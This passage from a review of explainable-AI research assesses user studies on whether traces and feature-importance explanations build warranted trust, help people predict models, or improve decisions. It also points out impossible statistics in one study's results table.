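The study can't support the claim about trust because it didn't test a different explanation or include a group without explanations. The researchers asked about initial trust in explainable AI, and 64% of participants agreed or strongly agreed, but the researchers don't compare this with participants' trust afterwards. The phases can't serve as the missing comparison because each explains a different part of the network. If everyone saw the phases in order, practice could also have made the later ones seem easier.

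The study also gave participants no task with a right answer, so it doesn't show whether they could have predicted a forecast or noticed a mistake. They rated whether the explanation "helped me make an informed decision", but they had no decision to make. Participants gave Phase 3 the highest ratings for trust, although the published traces for that phase give some neurons contradictory labels. If participants saw traces like those, the contradictions didn't stop them from trusting the explanations.

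A more basic problem is that seven of the 18 means in the main table of results are impossible given the other numbers in the same rows. For example, the table gives comprehensibility in phase 1 a mean of 4.88, a median of 3.91 and a maximum of 4.95. At least half of the scores must be 3.91 or lower, and the rest can't be above 4.95, so the mean can be at most (3.91 + 4.95)/2 = 4.43.

All seven means break the rule that a mean and a median can't differ by more than one standard deviation.

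| Rating | Phase | Printed mean | Median | Standard deviation | Mean with another first digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraneous load | 1 | 3.41 | 2.38 | 0.81 | 2.41 |
| Extraneous load | 2 | 4.12 | 2.09 | 0.77 | 2.12 |
| Extraneous load | 3 | 3.96 | 1.94 | 0.73 | 1.96 |
| Trust and usability | 2 | 3.10 | 4.13 | 0.63 | 4.10 |
| Comprehensibility | 1 | 4.88 | 3.91 | 0.70 | 3.88 |
| Comprehensibility | 3 | 3.37 | 4.40 | 0.58 | 4.37 |
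| Actionability | 1 | 4.61 | 3.63 | 0.72 | 3.61 |

The last column suggests that the first digits of the printed means are wrong. Changing only the first digit brings every mean to within 0.03 of its median. It also makes the means match the findings described in the text, that extraneous load fell and comprehensibility rose, whereas the printed means show the opposite. An error in the first digits is therefore likely, but only the researchers could confirm it.

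The decimals in the load scores are also puzzling. The score for each type of load comes from one statement with five possible answers, yet the lowest score for extraneous load in phase 3 is 1.01. An average of whole-number answers can be 1.01 only if it covers at least 67 answers. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers calculated these scores.

Danish and colleagues also report two checks on the questionnaire itself. Cronbach's alpha measures whether people answer related statements consistently, with 1 as the maximum. It was 0.81 for cognitive load, 0.89 for trust and usability, 0.87 for comprehensibility and 0.90 for actionability. McDonald's omega, a similar measure, ranged from 0.83 to 0.92. The 0.81 is surprising because the cognitive load scale combines statements about making an explanation harder to understand with statements about deepening someone's understanding, as if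 they measured the same thing.

The other check, a confirmatory factor analysis, tests whether the nine statements group together as intended. The comparative fit index was 0.91 and the Tucker–Lewis index 0.92, where values near 1 are good. Two measures of error, where lower is better, were 0.058 (RMSEA) and 0.051 (SRMR). The ratio of chi-squared to degrees of freedom was 1.92. These figures are also inconsistent, because by the standard formulas the Tucker–Lewis index must be lower than the comparative fit index whenever that ratio is above 1.

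Even without these problems, the checks would show only that people answered consistently. Someone can consistently agree with two of the nine statements, that a trace is "easy to understand" and "clear and easy to follow", even when the trace is wrong.

### Can people predict the network?

In a simulation test, a person tries to simulate the model by predicting its output. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes two types, which it attributes to 2020 work by Hase and Bansal. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, its output and an explanation, then predict the output for a changed version of the input.

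Forward simulation works only if the explanation doesn't reveal the answer. With the exact trace for (2, 1, 1), anyone can add up the contributions and the constant to get 4 without understanding the network. Counterfactual simulation avoids this problem because someone who knows that the forecast is 4 still has to work out that it would be 5 if the hour were 4, which requires knowing that the effect of the hour reverses at 2.

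According to the summary in *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), Hase and Bansal's results favoured LIME over rules for forward simulation, but favoured neither for counterfactual simulation. Researchers still use Hase and Bansal's design. For example, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) applies it to language models.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues ran the study closest to this subject. They trained small networks on two tables with six inputs each, one for judging wine quality and one for telling edible from poisonous mushrooms. They approximated each network with a simpler model and showed 340 people either its weights, its rules (a decision tree), or one of the two at random in each trial. Every participant predicted the network's output 40 times, sometimes with the explanation on screen and sometimes from memory, and saw the actual output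 after each prediction.

With the rules on screen, people matched the network 79% of the time for mushrooms and 75% for wine. From memory, they matched it 64% of the time for both, where guessing would give 50%. Weights were easier to remember, and hiding them made no significant difference. On wine, people did better from memory with weights than with rules (72% to 64%). On mushrooms, where the effects of the inputs are less linear, people did better with rules on screen than with weights on screen (79% to 66%).

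People then tried to reverse the network's prediction by changing one input, which was much harder. On wine, they succeeded 44% of the time with weights and 27% with rules. On mushrooms, the type of explanation made no significant difference.

These results are useful for choosing a format, but they don't show that either format helps. Every group saw explanations, so the scores from memory combine what people learned from the explanations with what they learned from the network's answers. The researchers chose cases in which the simpler model agreed with the network 90% of the time, so anyone who followed the displayed tree without mistakes would have scored 90%. People scored well below that, even though the researchers had excluded another 300 recruits who failed a comprehension test.

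An exact trace of a ReLU network contains both weights that apply within a linear region and rules that define the region. No group in this study saw the two formats together, so it remains unclear whether people could use the combination.

### How correct does an explanation have to be?

Baer and colleagues directly varied how correct an explanation was. They showed 200 people line graphs that a simulated AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. Each graph was a random, wandering line with an added peak or valley, and the class depended on whether it was a peak or a valley. A coloured band marked the part of the graph the AI had supposedly used. Depending on the group, the band covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the section that determined the class. After 20 practice graphs with feedback, people predicted the class of 20 more.

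| Correctness of the explanation | Correct predictions | People who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69% | 27% |
| 85% | 63% | 33% |
| 70% | 54% | 8% |
| 55% | 53% | 4% |

At 70% correctness, predictions were barely better than guessing, and dropping to 55% made no meaningful difference. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. A better faithfulness score may therefore not help users if the explanation is still too inaccurate to learn from.

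Many participants didn't notice that the explanations hadn't helped them. In the 70% group, 40% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, as did 37% in the 55% group, compared with 59% in the fully correct group. Ratings of the explanation correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy (0.28 to 0.43) when the explanation was fully correct, but most of the correlations were close to zero otherwise. This is direct evidence against replacing a task with a questionnaire like the one for Linear Lens.

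Full correctness wasn't enough either. Only 23 of the 51 people in that group got at least 80% of the predictions right, and 11 of those 23 described the wrong pattern or none. Those 11 may have learned to use the band without understanding the rule, or been unable to put the rule into words.

The experiment used no real network. Every group saw an explanation, so the results can't show whether a 70% correct explanation is worse than none. The percentages measure overlap with a known section of a graph, so they don't translate into scores on a deletion test.

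### Do explanations improve decisions?

The best recent test on tabular data found no improvement. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 decisions about cases such as loan applications and financial transactions. They saw a model's risk score, either alone or with one of eight versions of Shapley values, which differ in what they substitute for a missing input. The models were logistic regressions and tree ensembles, not neural networks.

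The table shows odds ratios for six versions. For correct decisions and confidence, a value above 1 means higher odds than with no explanation, whereas for clarity it means higher odds than average.

| Substitute for a missing input | Correct decision | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Average value | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Values from real cases (marginal) | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
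| Values drawn separately for each input | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Values that fit the known inputs (conditional) | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Values from altered cases with a target prediction | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |

None of the eight versions reliably improved people's accuracy or made them reliably faster on difficult cases, but several made them more confident. The version that uses zero did best on the deletion test, but people rated it the least clear, so a good faithfulness score doesn't guarantee a clear explanation.

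Oliveira e Silva and colleagues are right to warn about overconfidence, but their estimates are too imprecise to prove that explanations have no effect on accuracy. The version with the highest accuracy could plausibly do anything from lowering the odds of a correct decision by about 20% to raising them by about 70%.

One reason for such results may be that people don't read explanations closely. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict from a table of data whether students would drop out of university. Each person made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. Some saw no explanation, and the others saw how important each input was, shown by highlighting, a bar chart or text. The analysis covers 283 people, each with 15 cases.

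Spillner and colleagues found that people spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice in 45% of cases. They also hid an instruction inside one explanation, and 87% of the people who saw that explanation missed it. They concede that they hid it too well, in an easy case where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, but the result still shows that most people didn't read every explanation in full.

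People's accuracy rose from 65.5% before the AI's suggestion to 72.3% after it. The AI itself was right in 11 of the 15 cases, or 73%, so people would have done about as well by accepting every suggestion. Taking longer didn't seem to help. Final choices made in under two seconds were right 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those that took over 20 seconds, though people may have spent longer on harder cases.

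Catching a model's mistakes is the hardest part of deciding when to rely on it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a study of AI advice that draws on several kinds of data, found that explanations in words increased appropriate reliance (following correct advice and overruling wrong advice) by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But when the advice was wrong, people overruled it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance, so the explanations didn't measurably help people tell good advice from bad.

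Making explanations more appealing doesn't seem to solve this. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 30% of the people who saw only the AI's prediction were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar with neutral explanations and lower with explanations written to persuade. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) found that explanations made people trust the system more and feel that they understood it better, which partly explained why they relied on it too much. But people who scored higher on an objective measure of understanding made better decisions.

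Some evidence is more encouraging. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two studies in which an AI helped people judge texts. All three types of explanation improved decisions about whether a text was deceptive. They hardly helped people judge whether a text was positive or negative, because they added little that readers couldn't already see.

The same rule plausibly applies to traces. A building manager who knows that hot days increase electricity use learns little from a temperature contribution of +2. The manager is more likely to change a decision after learning that recent use only matters when it exceeds the hour by more than 1, because the manager couldn't have guessed that condition. But none of these studies gave people a trace through hidden neurons, so it is still unknown whether such a trace improves decisions.

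### Uses for developers

Developers have more time than a fraud analyst and can rerun the network, so a trace might help them more. There is little direct evidence on whether it helps them find errors. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), computer science graduate students looked for concepts that image classifiers should not use, such as features of the background. The study had only six sessions and used image models, so it provides little evidence about how well developers would find faults in a network for tabular data.

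Barua and colleagues designed Re3 for developers and offer it as a small toolkit for PyTorch, a common library for building networks. One proposed use is the what-if check. The main limit on this use is how far an input can move before the region's formula may stop applying, and the researchers measured this distance. A what-if tool therefore needs to warn the developer when a change switches any neuron on or off.

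Another proposed use is pruning, which means removing neurons to make a network smaller. Re3 shows which neurons are rarely active and which dominate, and Barua and colleagues describe these findings as clear targets for simplifying the network and for troubleshooting. But a rarely active neuron is only a candidate for removal, because it may still matter for some inputs. In the example network, h3 is inactive for 72% of inputs, but it is the only neuron that receives recent use. Without it, the forecast for (2, 1, 4) would fall from 6 to 4, and recent use would no longer affect any forecast. To justify pruning a neuron, a developer has to remove it and measure the error, including on the unusual cases that activate it.

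The evidence for controlling a network's output is better, because Melander and colleagues tested it directly by removing the channels that CODEC identified. The method is also fairly practical because it needs no labels or original training data, and learning the patterns for one layer took about three to seven minutes on a single graphics processor.

These experiments measured control over the network, not whether the method helps developers work better. Switching off the ability to recognise one kind of spider is easier than repairing a fault, because a repair requires knowing what the network should do instead. A fair test would plant a known fault in a small network, such as a weight with the wrong sign. It would then compare how often developers find and fix the fault when given a trace, a deliberately wrong trace, or only the weights and a way to run the network.
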